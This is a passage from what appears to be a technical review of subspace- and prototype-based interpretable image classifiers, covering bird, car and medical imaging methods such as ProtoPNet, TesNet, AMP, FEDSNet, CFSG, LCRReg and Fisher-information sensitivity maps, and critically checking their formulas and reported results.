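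In MGCW, non-linear layers follow the module, so measuring how much an axis or subspace contributes to the output would require an attribution method or an intervention. Chen and colleagues had already used an intervention for plain concept whitening. They shuffled the values of one axis among the test images and divided the new classification loss by the old one. For the class "airfield", shuffling the airplane axis raised the loss much more than shuffling unrelated axes did. The MGCW paper reports no such test for an axis or a whole subspace. Shuffling all the nape axes together and recording the gap between two species' logits would measure how much the nape subspace helps to distinguish them.

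Debot and Marra propose a related score for models with an unlabelled channel. It is the fraction of predictions that stay the same when that channel no longer depends on the image. Applied to MGCW's free axes, it would show how often the classifier's predictions depend on them. To learn whether the axes separate two similar species, one would have to calculate the score for that pair alone.

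## Fine-grained classifiers built from subspaces

Concept whitening and MGCW change only one layer of a network, so even an axis with a clear meaning may have little effect on the predicted species. A stricter approach builds the decision rule itself from directions or subspaces. The class score is then a sum or a distance that an analyst can write out in full without a separate attribution method, although its terms may not mean anything to a person.

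### Scoring parts against stored examples

Many of these classifiers descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each class. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length as the activation vector at one position in an image. The network measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and the activation vector at every position in a 7 × 7 grid, then converts it into

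similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. It keeps the highest similarity in the image for each prototype, and a linear layer turns these scores into logits.

During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest activation vector from a training image of the same class, so every prototype corresponds to an image patch that a person can look at. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The explanation pairs patches of the photograph with the prototype patches they resemble.

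Chen, Li and colleagues contrast this with post hoc methods, since the classifier uses the similarities it displays. That is true from the prototype layer onwards, but the earlier layers are an ordinary convolutional network, and two patches with similar activation vectors may not look alike to a person. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) therefore ask for a recognisable prototype, a visible resemblance between the prototype and the patch it matches, and an understandable decision. They show one prototype that points to an irrelevant piece of background. They also warn that the rectangle ProtoPNet draws around a prototype can include parts of the object that did not activate it.

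### TesNet

TesNet, from *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), is an early design that gives each class its own subspace. Ten basis vectors span each subspace, and the similarity between a basis vector and an image is the largest dot product between that vector and the image's features at any position. The training loss includes one penalty that pushes the basis vectors of a class towards length 1 and right angles to each other, and another that pushes the subspaces of different classes apart.

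Each class's logit is a sum of similarities multiplied by weights. For a photograph of a European goldfinch, the wing had a similarity of 5.792 to one basis vector. Multiplied by a weight of 1.021, this contributed 5.913 to the goldfinch logit. The terms summed to 38.137 for the goldfinch and 14.879 for the black-capped vireo.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalties on bird classification with six network architectures. The penalty for right angles raised accuracy by up to 0.7 percentage points in five of them and lowered it by 1.3 in the sixth. Adding the penalty for separating classes raised it by a further 0.7 to 2.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from separating classes rather than the parts within a class. The paper's supplement confirms that TesNet's basis vectors were nearly perpendicular, while ProtoPNet's prototypes were correlated, but perpendicular vectors don't necessarily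 represent different parts of a bird.

### Why prototypes collapse

Several prototypes of a class often end up responding to the same region, a problem called prototype collapse. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute it to cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. This loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly if the classes move further apart relative to the spread within each one. Late in training, this leads to neural collapse, in which the final-layer activation vectors of each class converge towards their mean and the class means spread out at equal distances from one another.

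If all the activation vectors of a class approach the mean **μ**, each of the class's prototypes matches best by moving to **μ** too. Ten prototypes then supply the same evidence ten times. A penalty like TesNet's discourages this, but it is only one term in the loss, and the classification term may outweigh it.

The argument is plausible but incomplete. Neural collapse describes one vector per image, whereas a prototype network uses a vector for each position in the image, such as a head or a wing. Jia and colleagues assume that these vectors also converge, but their experiments don't track this. If they converged completely, perpendicular prototypes would be little help. Suppose every position in every image of a class gave the vector (1, 1). Two prototypes, one along each axis, would both respond with strength 1 at every position, so they would pick out the same evidence.

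### Adaptive Manifold Prototypes

Jia and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), requires the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular to one another, instead of only penalizing departures from right angles. Each class has *K* prototypes, which are unit vectors. The set of all possible choices of *K* perpendicular unit vectors is called the Stiefel manifold. Each training step moves the prototypes along this manifold and then corrects any remaining error in the angles, so two prototypes of a class can never become parallel.

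The logit of a class is

logit = Σ_k σ_k × max over positions of (**u**_k·**a**)²,

where **u**_k is a prototype direction, **a** is the activation vector at a position and σ_k is a capacity weight that cannot be negative. Suppose an image has just two positions, with activation vectors (3, 1) and (0, 2), and the class has prototypes along the two axes with capacity weights of 1. The first prototype responds most at the first position and contributes 9. The second responds most at the second position and contributes 4, so the logit is 13.

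The capacity weights determine how many dimensions a class uses. Every class starts with ten directions. After each ordinary update, AMP subtracts a small constant from every capacity weight and sets any negative result to zero, which removes the corresponding direction from the class. In the end, most bird images had three active prototypes and most car images had four. Jia and colleagues interpret these counts as the number of parts each category needs. This penalty looks too weak to explain the pruning. At the reported settings, it subtracts at most 0.0000001 per update, or less than 0.002 over 100 passes through the 5,994 bird images. Unless the capacity weights start very small or have their own learning rate, the classification loss must remove most of the directions, presumably those that also respond to other classes.

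Two further penalties apply to the map of where each direction is active. One favours maps concentrated in a small area, and the other discourages directions of the same class from being active in the same place. The second penalty suits parts such as a head and a wing better than the colour and texture of one wing, which occupy the same pixels.

The unit of explanation in AMP is a single direction, as it is in TesNet, and the subspace keeps the directions of a class distinct. Jia and colleagues instead present the subspace as the classifier's unit, and they add these penalties on the grounds that the axes inside a subspace are otherwise arbitrary. But the logit depends on the axes even without the penalties, because each direction takes its maximum at its own position. Rotating the two prototypes in the example by 45 degrees within the same plane changes their contributions to 8 and 2 and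 lowers the logit from 13 to 10.

The link to stored examples is also looser than in ProtoPNet. Replacing the directions with real activation vectors would generally make them no longer orthogonal, so AMP leaves them unchanged and displays the training patch with the strongest response. This patch is an illustration, like the patches that most activate an SAE feature. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch with a value of −3 along a direction counts as much as one with a value of 3.

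### Accuracy and faithfulness of AMP

The main tests used CUB and Stanford Cars, a collection of images of 196 car models, with images cropped to the object. The table gives results on birds, with accuracies for a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype finds the same body part in different images, and stability measures how reliably it does so when noise is added. OIRR compares a prototype's activity outside the bird with its activity inside. DAUC is the area under the curve of the class score as pixels are removed in order of importance. Higher is better for the first three columns and lower is better for the last two.

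| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | OIRR | DAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 6.20 |
| TesNet | 86.2 | 61.5 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 5.45 |
| MGProto, a recent prototype model | 86.6 | 71.4 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 4.02 |
| AMP | 88.4 | 76.8 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 3.45 |
| AMP without the Stiefel condition | 85.2 | 65.0 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 4.95 |
| AMP without capacity weights | 87.9 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 28.9 | 3.55 |
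| AMP without the penalty for spread-out maps | 87.0 | 73.2 | 47.8 | 30.4 | 3.92 |
| AMP without the penalty for overlap | 88.1 | 74.6 | 48.6 | 29.1 | 3.60 |

The Stiefel condition matters most, and without it AMP is less accurate than TesNet. The effects of the capacity weights and the overlap penalty are mostly no larger than the reported errors, which are about 2 points for consistency, stability and OIRR and 0.4 for DAUC.

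These results support using the condition, but they do not yet show that a strict condition beats a penalty, because the table has no version of AMP that uses TesNet's penalty instead. It is also unclear what replaced the condition in the ablation. If the directions were completely unconstrained, neither their lengths nor the angles between them were fixed, and either change could have worsened the results.

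Jia and colleagues describe the gains as causal faithfulness. DAUC does involve an intervention, but on pixels, like the patch removal in the butterfly study. Calculating the effect of removing a direction from the logit would need no experiment, since the direction's contribution is a term in the sum. It is harder to establish what the direction responds to.

In a user study, 50 participants judged how distinct the highlighted parts were, whether the evidence was sufficient to recognise the object, and how free the explanation was of superfluous parts. AMP did better than ProtoPNet and TesNet, which is some evidence that its explanations look sensible to people. But these ratings are impressions, whereas participants in the HU-MCD study had to match image regions to concepts and could be wrong. A neat set of parts could receive good ratings even if nobody could say what made the network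 respond to them.

### Distance to a class subspace

A second family of classifiers represents each class by a subspace and measures how far an image lies from it. *Frequency-Enhanced Dual-Subspace Networks for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method when there are only a few labelled examples. Its network, FEDSNet, trains on one set of classes. In each test, it receives one or five labelled images of each of five new classes and sorts further images among them.

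To build a class subspace, FEDSNet subtracts the mean **μ** of the labelled examples from each one and finds the main directions of variation in what is left. If the columns of P are these directions, a new image with activation vector **q** has the squared distance

d = ‖(**q** − **μ**) − PPᵀ(**q** − **μ**)‖².

For example, suppose both class means are at the origin, class A's subspace is the plane of axes 1 and 2, and class B's is the plane of axes 1 and 3. The vector (3, 4, 0) lies in A's plane, so its distance from A is 0. Its projection onto B's plane is (3, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 4, 0), so its distance from B is 4. The formula gives 16, so the image belongs to A.

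This reverses the role that subspaces have had so far. Moving an image along a direction inside the class subspace doesn't change its distance from that subspace, so the subspace contains the variation that the classifier tolerates, such as changes of pose, while the residual decides the class. Visualising the directions of a species' subspace would show how its photographs differ from one another, not what distinguishes the species. By contrast, the concept subspace network in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness* (2022) in effect projects an activation vector onto a subspace that runs through the prototypes, and compares distances only within that subspace.

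With so few examples, the subspace can capture little variation. A single labelled image is its own mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. FEDSNet adds a tiny amount of random noise for numerical stability, and as the formulas stand, the only direction it finds is that of the noise. Ignoring one random direction out of hundreds hardly changes a distance, so the one-shot classifier in effect compares new images with the single example. Five examples span at most four dimensions once their mean is subtracted. FEDSNet keeps up to five, so the step meant to discard minor variation removes nothing.

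### Spatial and frequency subspaces

FEDSNet builds two subspaces for each class. The first, a spatial subspace, is built from the network's activation vectors unchanged. For the second, Wang and colleagues treat each channel's values across the image grid as a small picture and use the discrete cosine transform to split it into smooth and rapidly changing patterns. They keep the smooth, low-frequency patterns, reweight the channels and convert the result back to grid values. They reason that smooth patterns capture an object's overall shape, while rapidly changing ones include a lot of background clutter.

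The fusion rule adds the two squared distances:

total distance = α × spatial distance + (1 − α) × frequency distance.

The weights α and 1 − α are the softmax of two learned numbers, so both are positive. Suppose the image above has squared distances to A and B of 0 and 16 in the spatial view, and 9 and 1 in the frequency view. With α = 0.5, the weighted totals are 4.5 for A and 8.5 for B, so the classifier chooses A. With α = 0.3, they are 6.3 and 5.5, so it chooses B. The formula doesn't make the weights depend on the image or the class, although Wang and colleagues say that they adapt to the task.

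The natural comparison is DSN, an earlier network with one spatial subspace per class. These are the accuracies with ResNet-12, the larger of the two networks tested:

| Dataset | DSN, one example | FEDSNet, one example | DSN, five examples | FEDSNet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 75.48 | 80.23 | 90.55 | 90.78 |
| Aircraft | 65.17 | 65.72 | 86.15 | 86.33 |
| Dogs | 69.76 | 70.85 | 81.51 | 86.87 |
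| Cars | 83.96 | 85.04 | 94.03 | 95.75 |

FEDSNet is better in every column, though only slightly for aircraft. Shape information probably doesn't explain the gains, because ResNet-12 averages each channel over all positions before the distances are calculated. The average of a channel is its lowest-frequency pattern, which the filter always keeps, and every other pattern averages to zero. Unless the code contains a step the paper omits, both views therefore have the same averaged vector, apart from the reweighting of the channels.

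The smaller network, Conv-4, keeps the positions separate, so the filter has an effect there. In the one-example test on cars, adding the frequency view raised accuracy from 40.17% to 52.13%, and the complete model reached 53.19%. The main comparison gives 60.42% for what appears to be the same test. Some of the improvement may come from the larger size, since the complete model has 5.24 million parameters and DSN has 0.11 million. The complete model also takes 277 milliseconds per task, compared with 115 for DSN. With ResNet-12 the extra time is small, at 147 milliseconds instead of 125.

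The labels "texture" and "structure" come from the design of the two branches. The paper includes attention maps as illustrations, but it doesn't test whether the frequency subspace responds to an object's outline, for example by changing a bird's outline without changing its plumage. It also doesn't include a study in which people interpret either subspace. FEDSNet's subspaces help classification, but there is no evidence that they help explanation.

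### Shared, specific and confounding parts

*Fine-Grained Generalization via Structuralizing Concept and Feature Space* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) presents Concept-Feature Structuralized Generalization (CFSG), which assigns roles to its subspaces in advance. CFSG addresses changes of domain, such as when a network learns from photographs of birds and then has to recognise paintings of them. It divides a layer's channels by their position in the list into common, specific and confounding parts, in the ratio 5:3:2. Each subspace is a group of neurons because CFSG does not rotate the activation space.

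The channels have no roles at first and acquire them during training, which uses labels at four levels (species, genus, family and order). One term of the loss makes the common part of an image similar at neighbouring levels, and another makes the common parts of species in the same genus similar. A third makes the specific parts of different classes dissimilar, and a fourth discourages the three parts from duplicating one another. The confounding part holds whatever the other two leave out, since no term trains it to represent background or artistic style.

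Wang and colleagues also rely on neural collapse, which for them is useful. Late in training, the final layer's weights for each class line up with the class mean, so they treat the weights as a prototype of the class and divide them in the same way. The logit is

logit = λ_c **w**_c·**a**_c + λ_s **w**_s·**a**_s + λ_n **w**_n·**a**_n + *b*,

where the subscripts stand for the common, specific and confounding parts. This is the sum of contributions from the first section with an adjustable factor on each term. All three factors are 1 during training. Afterwards the researchers set them by hand, and for a network trained on paintings and tested on photographs the best values were 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05.

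The table compares versions of the method on CUB photographs and a matching set of 3,047 paintings. FSDG, the earlier method that CFSG extends, has the training constraints but not the divided weights.

| Version | Photographs to paintings | Paintings to photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither constraints nor divided weights | 56.76 | 46.53 |
| Constraints only (FSDG) | 61.84 | 49.46 |
| Divided weights only | 57.50 | 60.00 |
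| Both (CFSG) | 67.50 | 65.62 |
| Both, with learned factors | 61.06 | 48.94 |

CFSG looks much better than FSDG, but the advantage disappears when the factors are learned in training. The learned factors give almost no weight to the specific and confounding parts. The paper describes adjusting the factors by hand for the best generalisation and plots accuracy on the photographs for different settings. If the researchers chose the factors from that plot, the photographs were not an unseen domain.

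The third row is also odd. Accuracy on photographs rose by 13 points, although weighting the parts differently should have little effect without the constraints, because nothing then distinguishes the channels of one part from those of another. The test sample might explain the rise. Every accuracy reported for CFSG with hand-set factors matches a whole multiple of 1/320 after rounding, as expected from a test on 320 images, or ten batches of 32. The figures for FSDG and for the learned factors don't follow this pattern. If the two groups of results come from different samples, the comparison is unreliable. Even a random sample of 320 would have a standard error of about 2.6 points.

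To check what the parts represent, Wang and colleagues compared the similarity of class weights with the similarity of species in the taxonomy, using selected species. The rank correlation was 0.97 for CFSG and 0.69 for a network without the division. Since the training constraints use the taxonomy, this mainly confirms that training had its intended effect. Measured separately, the correlations were 0.97 for the common part, 0.97 for the specific part and 0.91 for the confounding part. If the confounding part held only background or style, it should have little relation to the taxonomy. If the specific part held only the differences between species, it should follow the taxonomy less closely than the common part does. The test therefore doesn't confirm that the parts took on the roles the researchers intended and named them for.

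### The cost of a built-in explanation

A built-in explanation applies only to the classifier that contains it. If a museum already uses a bird classifier, training AMP would produce a second classifier, and the explanations would apply to that one, not the museum's. AMP also requires training the whole network, and its tests relied on hand-drawn boxes around every bird. DRSA fits subspaces to an existing network, which took about an hour at most.

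Accuracy may suffer too, but the size of the loss depends on the comparison. In AMP's experiments, a plain ResNet-34 recognises 86.7% of cars and AMP 91.3%, which suggests that building in explanations doesn't reduce accuracy. In the TesNet paper, however, a plain ResNet-34 reaches 92.6% on cropped images from the same collection. The training procedures differ, so neither comparison is conclusive. On birds, AMP also beats the TesNet paper's plain ResNet-34, by 85.5% to 82.2%. Specialised classifiers without built-in explanations do slightly better than AMP. The best one in AMP's bird tests reaches 89.2%, against 88.4% for AMP. The loss is clearer for CFSG. Compared with FSDG, a version with a single feature extractor scored 0.64 points higher on paintings but 5.43 points lower on photographs like those it was trained on.

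The contributions to a logit are exact, but they are less convenient for explaining a choice between two similar species, because AMP and TesNet give every class its own subspace. If two butterflies both have white dots, each class needs its own direction for them, so the explanation lists the dots twice and the reader has to notice that the two entries nearly cancel. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) describes other prototype networks that let classes share prototypes, which makes explanations shorter.

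All classes in CFSG share the same three parts, so the logit gap between two species is the sum of one contribution from each part. If the parts match their names, the specific part should contribute most of the gap between two species of the same genus, and the common part little. Wang and colleagues don't report these contributions, which would test this more directly than the correlation with the taxonomy does.

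## Subspaces in medical image classifiers

Medical image classifiers often have to separate classes that look alike, such as benign and malignant growths. Doctors also want to know which findings favour one diagnosis over another, and in a classifier this corresponds to the logit gap between two classes. Much of the work on subspaces in medical imaging has other aims. A mammography study uses them to describe where a network holds information, a study of eye disease to constrain training, and a method based on Fisher information to find the image changes that would most affect the prediction. None of these studies calculates how much a subspace of activation space contributes to a diagnosis.

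### One direction and its residual in mammograms

A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector **z**, and rebuilds the image from it. Its encoder produces a mean and a variance for each entry, and training draws **z** at random from that distribution. Bertrand and Cardei (2026), in *Gradient-Based Latent Decomposition Reveals Mechanisms of Feature Degradation in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, trained such a network, with a 256-entry latent vector, on 3,550 regions cut from mammograms, keeping 520 for the final test. Two small output heads each take all of **z** as input. One classifies the lesion as a mass or a calcification, and the other as benign or malignant. Bertrand and Cardei call these tasks stage 1 and stage 2, although neither head uses the other's output.

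For each image, they calculate the gradient of one lesion-type logit with respect to **z** and rescale it to length 1. If **ĝ** is the result, the split is

**z**₁ = (**z**·**ĝ**)**ĝ** and **z**_res = **z** − **z**₁.

The aligned part **z**₁ is the projection of **z** onto a single direction, and the residual **z**_res is perpendicular to it. The aligned part was about 4.4% as long as **z**, and Bertrand and Cardei assign the other 95.6% to the residual. They conclude that the coarse lesion-type labels organise only one direction of the latent space. In their account, evidence of malignancy depends mainly on the residual, where nothing protects it from damage.

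The figure of 95.6% is a slip, because the lengths of perpendicular vectors don't add up in this way. By Pythagoras' theorem, a vector whose aligned part has 4.4% of its length has a residual with 99.9% of its length. More importantly, almost any single direction holds a small share of a vector in a large space. Bertrand and Cardei give 1/√256, or 6.25%, as the expected share for a random direction, and the observed share did not differ significantly from it. The share also shrank when they made the latent vector longer:

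| Latent entries | Aligned share (%) | Expected for a random direction (%) | AUC, lesion type | AUC, malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 0.799 | 0.562 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 0.848 | 0.498 |
| 128 | 8.7 | 8.8 | 0.873 | 0.574 |
| 256 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 0.866 | 0.552 |
| 512 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.868 | 0.563 |

The paper gives both 4.4% and 3.9% for 256 entries. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for the bird concepts, so 0.5 is chance. The aligned share fell by almost four-fifths between the shortest and the longest vector, but the AUC for malignancy stayed the same, so a small aligned share doesn't explain why malignancy is hard to predict.

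A part's length also doesn't determine how much it contributes to the logit. Suppose **z** is (1, 20) and the logit is five times the first entry. The aligned part, (1, 0), has 5% of the length of **z** but contributes the whole logit, so the residual, (0, 20), contributes nothing. A similar result holds for the lesion-type logit in the mammography network if relevance is estimated in the simplest way, as the dot product of the gradient with the latent vector. The residual contributes zero to this estimate because the residual is by definition perpendicular to the gradient.

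Bertrand and Cardei tested the two parts more directly by giving each one to the heads without the other. These are the AUCs:

| Input to the heads | Lesion type | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole latent vector | 0.866 | 0.552 |
| Aligned part only | 0.611 | 0.523 |
| Residual only | 0.801 | 0.538 |

The residual is enough to predict lesion type fairly well. If the head were linear, the logit that defined the split would have the same value for every residual, so these predictions must depend on the other logit or on non-linear steps in the head. Non-linearity also makes **ĝ** differ from image to image. The aligned part then lies along a different line for each image, so the division is less stable than the name "subspace" suggests.

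For malignancy, the AUC of 0.552 is close to chance (95% confidence interval 0.500 to 0.602), so there is little performance to attribute to either part. The residual outperforms the aligned part by only 0.015, which is far too small to interpret with this much uncertainty. The residual also has 255 dimensions, while the aligned part has one. Removing a random direction might leave a residual that performs just as well, but the study reports random controls only for single directions and only for lesion type. In that test, the aligned direction scored 0.611, which was not significantly better than the random average of 0.525.

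Another problem with the proposed cause is that the coarse lesion-type labels were not the only ones that shaped the latent space. Training also used the malignancy labels, with equal weight. The malignancy head has its own gradient, and Bertrand and Cardei do not measure how much of **z** lies along it.

Bertrand and Cardei also compare predictions for each original image with predictions for its reconstruction. The predicted lesion type stayed the same 5 percentage points more often than the malignancy prediction (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). This difference may only reflect weak predictions, since a head whose scores lie close to the threshold changes its prediction easily. Children's chest X-rays would be a better test. On those, the same design separated pneumonia from healthy lungs with an AUC of 0.986 and bacterial from viral pneumonia with an AUC of 0.820, and the difference in stability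 was 5.6 percentage points. Because the finer distinction is well above chance, testing the aligned part and the residual separately could be informative, but they report that test only for mammograms.

### Training a network towards a concept subspace

A network can learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but have no medical connection with it. An example would be a mark that a particular hospital's camera leaves on its pictures. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called LCRReg in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. It is meant to prevent shortcut learning by pushing activation vectors towards a subspace built from medical concepts. They apply it to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, are an early sign of the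 disease.

To find a direction for microaneurysms, they cut annotated examples out of retinal photographs and paste them onto pictures of healthy eyes. They also make a version of each picture with patches of healthy tissue in place of the microaneurysms, so that traces of the pasting don't distinguish the two groups. They pass 128 pairs through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups' activation vectors. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The classifier could barely separate the two groups when all the patches in a picture came from a single source image, and ten source images worked better than five.

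The vectors of all the chosen concepts span the concept subspace. If P projects onto it, the penalty for an activation vector **a** is the cosine distance between the vector and its projection:

penalty = 1 − (**a**·P**a**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖P**a**‖) = 1 − ‖P**a**‖ / ‖**a**‖.

The second form follows because **a**·P**a** equals ‖P**a**‖². If the subspace is the first axis and **a** is (3, 4), the penalty is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The penalty is 0 for a vector inside the subspace and 1 for a vector perpendicular to it. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus α times this penalty. Corbetta and colleagues prefer the cosine to the ordinary distance because a network could reduce the distance by shrinking all its activations.

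The penalty applies equally to healthy and diseased eyes and does not depend on sign, so (−3, 0) satisfies it as well as (3, 0) does. It pushes the layer to represent every image in terms of the concepts, but only the classification loss pushes healthy and diseased eyes toward different ends. Microaneurysms are the only concept named for the main retinopathy experiment, so the subspace there appears to be a single direction.

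The first tests used Elements, a synthetic collection of shapes. The network had to detect squares, and every square in the training images had diagonal stripes that were missing from the test images. The cosine penalty significantly improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. It also helped in harder versions with several concepts or classes, although Corbetta and colleagues had chosen the settings for the simplest version.

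For the retinal photographs, they added artificial markers that matched the diagnosis during training, then tested the network on images with the markers switched between the classes. With ResNet-50, LCRReg did better on this test than training the network to predict the concept as a second task. An appendix gives the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of four other networks:

| Network | Switched markers, ordinary training | Switched markers, LCRReg | No markers, ordinary training | No markers, LCRReg |
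|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14.8 | 31.5 | 75.3 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7 | 65.7 | 88.9 | 85.3 |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0 | 49.1 | 79.7 | 66.3 |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score far below that means the network is relying on the markers. LCRReg reduces this dependence in every case, but only DenseNet-121 ends up above chance. InceptionV3 gains 31 points with switched markers and loses 13 on images without markers. Corbetta and colleagues report that the improvements are not statistically significant for individual networks.

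The results also depend on choosing α well. When the researchers tuned the settings on validation images with the same markers as the training set, LCRReg barely helped, because the tuning favoured networks that used the markers. They got the better results with settings from the experiments on synthetic shapes, including an α of 100. A hospital that doesn't know which shortcuts its data contain could choose a weaker penalty for the same reason if it relied on ordinary validation.

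A more realistic test used five other collections of retinal photographs, without switched markers. LCRReg raised the ordinary network's average balanced accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. The strongest competitor, PCBM-h, scored 59.8%, or 61.2% with LCRReg added. The gains were statistically significant overall but small compared with the drop in accuracy on new data. On the collection used for training, the ordinary network had scored 96.8% and the LCRReg network 94.7%.

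PCBM-h classifies images from concept scores and then fits a second predictor to what those scores don't explain, much as ELUDE does with its subspace. Without the second predictor, its accuracy on the retinal task was not significantly different from chance. The full model evidently relied mostly on evidence outside the concept scores, which suggests that microaneurysms, as represented by these vectors, are far from a complete explanation of the classifier.

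None of the comparisons replaces the concept subspace with a random subspace of the same size. A penalty this strong would restrict the layer with any subspace, so some of the gain could come from the restriction itself. Corbetta and colleagues show heatmaps in which the trained network relies less on the markers, but they do not measure how much the concept subspace contributes to the logits.

### Directions in the image that change the prediction

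Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, look for subspaces of the input. They treat an image as one long vector of pixel values and ask which small changes to it would change the predicted probabilities most. If p_c is the probability of class *c* and **g**_c is the gradient of log p_c with respect to the pixels, the Fisher information matrix for that image is

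F = Σ_c p_c **g**_c **g**_cᵀ.

A small change **δ** to the image shifts the predicted probabilities by about ½ **δ**ᵀF**δ** in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The prediction is therefore most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. The method projects the image onto these eigenvectors to get a sensitive component, then subtracts this from the image to get the complementary component.

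A classifier with *C* classes has at most *C* − 1 sensitive directions. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Since p_c **g**_c is the gradient of p_c, this gives

Σ_c p_c **g**_c = 0.

With two classes, **g**₁ and **g**₂ must therefore lie on the same line. It is the line along the gradient of *s*, the gap between the two logits, and the matrix reduces to

F = p₁p₂ (∇s)(∇s)ᵀ.

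A chest X-ray of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels then has one sensitive direction. The prediction does not change, at least to this approximation, along the more than a million directions at right angles to it. The small number of classes also makes the calculation practical. F would have about a trillion entries for such an image, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a much smaller *C* × *C* matrix.

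For example, suppose an image has only two pixels and the logit gap is s = 2x₁ − x₂. The gradient is (2, −1). The image (3, 1) splits into a sensitive component of (2, −1) and a complementary component of (1, 2). The first has a logit gap of 5, like the original image, and the second has a gap of 0. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so each image has its own sensitive direction. The logit gap also no longer splits exactly between the two components.

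Sengupta and Anastasio tested VGG16 and ResNet-18 on three tasks. The first was detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays (140 test images). The second was sorting retinal scans into normal eyes, eyes with deposits called drusen, and eyes with abnormal new blood vessels (300 test images). The third was detecting a faint artificial spot at an unknown position in the white matter of simulated brain MRI scans. Precision and recall were about 0.98 for the retinal scans and 0.77 to 0.80 for the X-rays.

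They then replaced 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels with random noise. Noise on the strongest pixels of the sensitive component damaged classification much more than noise on the weakest pixels of the complementary component. The ratio between the two results was higher than for Grad-CAM and five other heatmap methods on every task. This confirms that the method finds pixels where noise affects classification, but the comparison with the other methods favours it. Grad-CAM and its variants highlight broad regions, and Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) remove whole regions when they test such maps in *NObSP*, because single pixels are too fine a scale. The complementary component also consists largely of the original image, so its weakest pixels may just be dark background.

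For the two-class tasks, the sensitive component is the gradient of the logit gap multiplied by a single number, so it ranks the pixels the same way as a plain gradient map of that gap. Sengupta and Anastasio do not compare their method with such a map, so the X-ray results do not show an advantage over this much older technique. Only the retinal task, which has three classes, can have a two-dimensional sensitive subspace.

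In the simulated scans, the sensitive component was concentrated near the artificial spot. It lay near the enlarged heart in example X-rays and near the diseased layers in retinal scans. For the X-rays, VGG16's maps were concentrated near the borders of the heart and ResNet-18's were more spread out, although the two networks performed similarly. Sengupta and Anastasio describe these patterns from pictures and say that claims about medical relevance would need a comparison with expert annotations.

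Sensitivity to small changes is also a limited guide to what the classifier uses. If a heart is so enlarged that the network's response has levelled off, slightly changing its outline may have no effect, even though removing the enlargement would reverse the diagnosis. The maps can also change easily. After a standard adversarial attack, which alters each pixel slightly to mislead the classifier, the sensitive maps for the X-rays and retinal scans had almost no correlation with the original maps. Sengupta and Anastasio take this as evidence of sensitivity, but it would also make the maps hard for a doctor to rely on.

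### Single patterns in chest X-rays

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) explain chest X-ray diagnoses with thousands of separate features. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a different layer's activation vector instead of rebuilding their input. They train 100 transcoders with 15,000 features each and select about 5,000 of the 1.5 million features as consistent visual patterns. A linear classifier uses these patterns to predict five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. It relies on 20 to 50 patterns per finding, and each pattern contributes its activation multiplied by its weight.

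Such a list is easy to calculate but long, and several patterns may represent much the same thing. The patterns also have no names yet. Tang and colleagues plan to have a language model describe each pattern from the images in which it is most active, and then to ask radiologists to assess the explanations for 100 cases. They expect descriptions such as "enlarged cardiac silhouette".

The transcoders receive the radiologist's written report along with the image. The researchers extracted the diagnostic labels from the same reports, so a pattern could predict an enlarged heart because the report mentions one. Such a pattern's contribution would do little to explain how a network interprets the X-ray. The contributions explain the new linear classifier. Tang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.88 for the original classifier but no separate figure for the new one.

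*Mammo-SAE* (2025) also looks for single features in a mammogram model. It ranks them by their average activation on images with a finding such as a mass, then examines the image regions where they are most active. A feature that is active on every mammogram could rank highly, so the ranking alone doesn't show that a feature is specific to that finding.

### Contributions to the gap between two diagnoses

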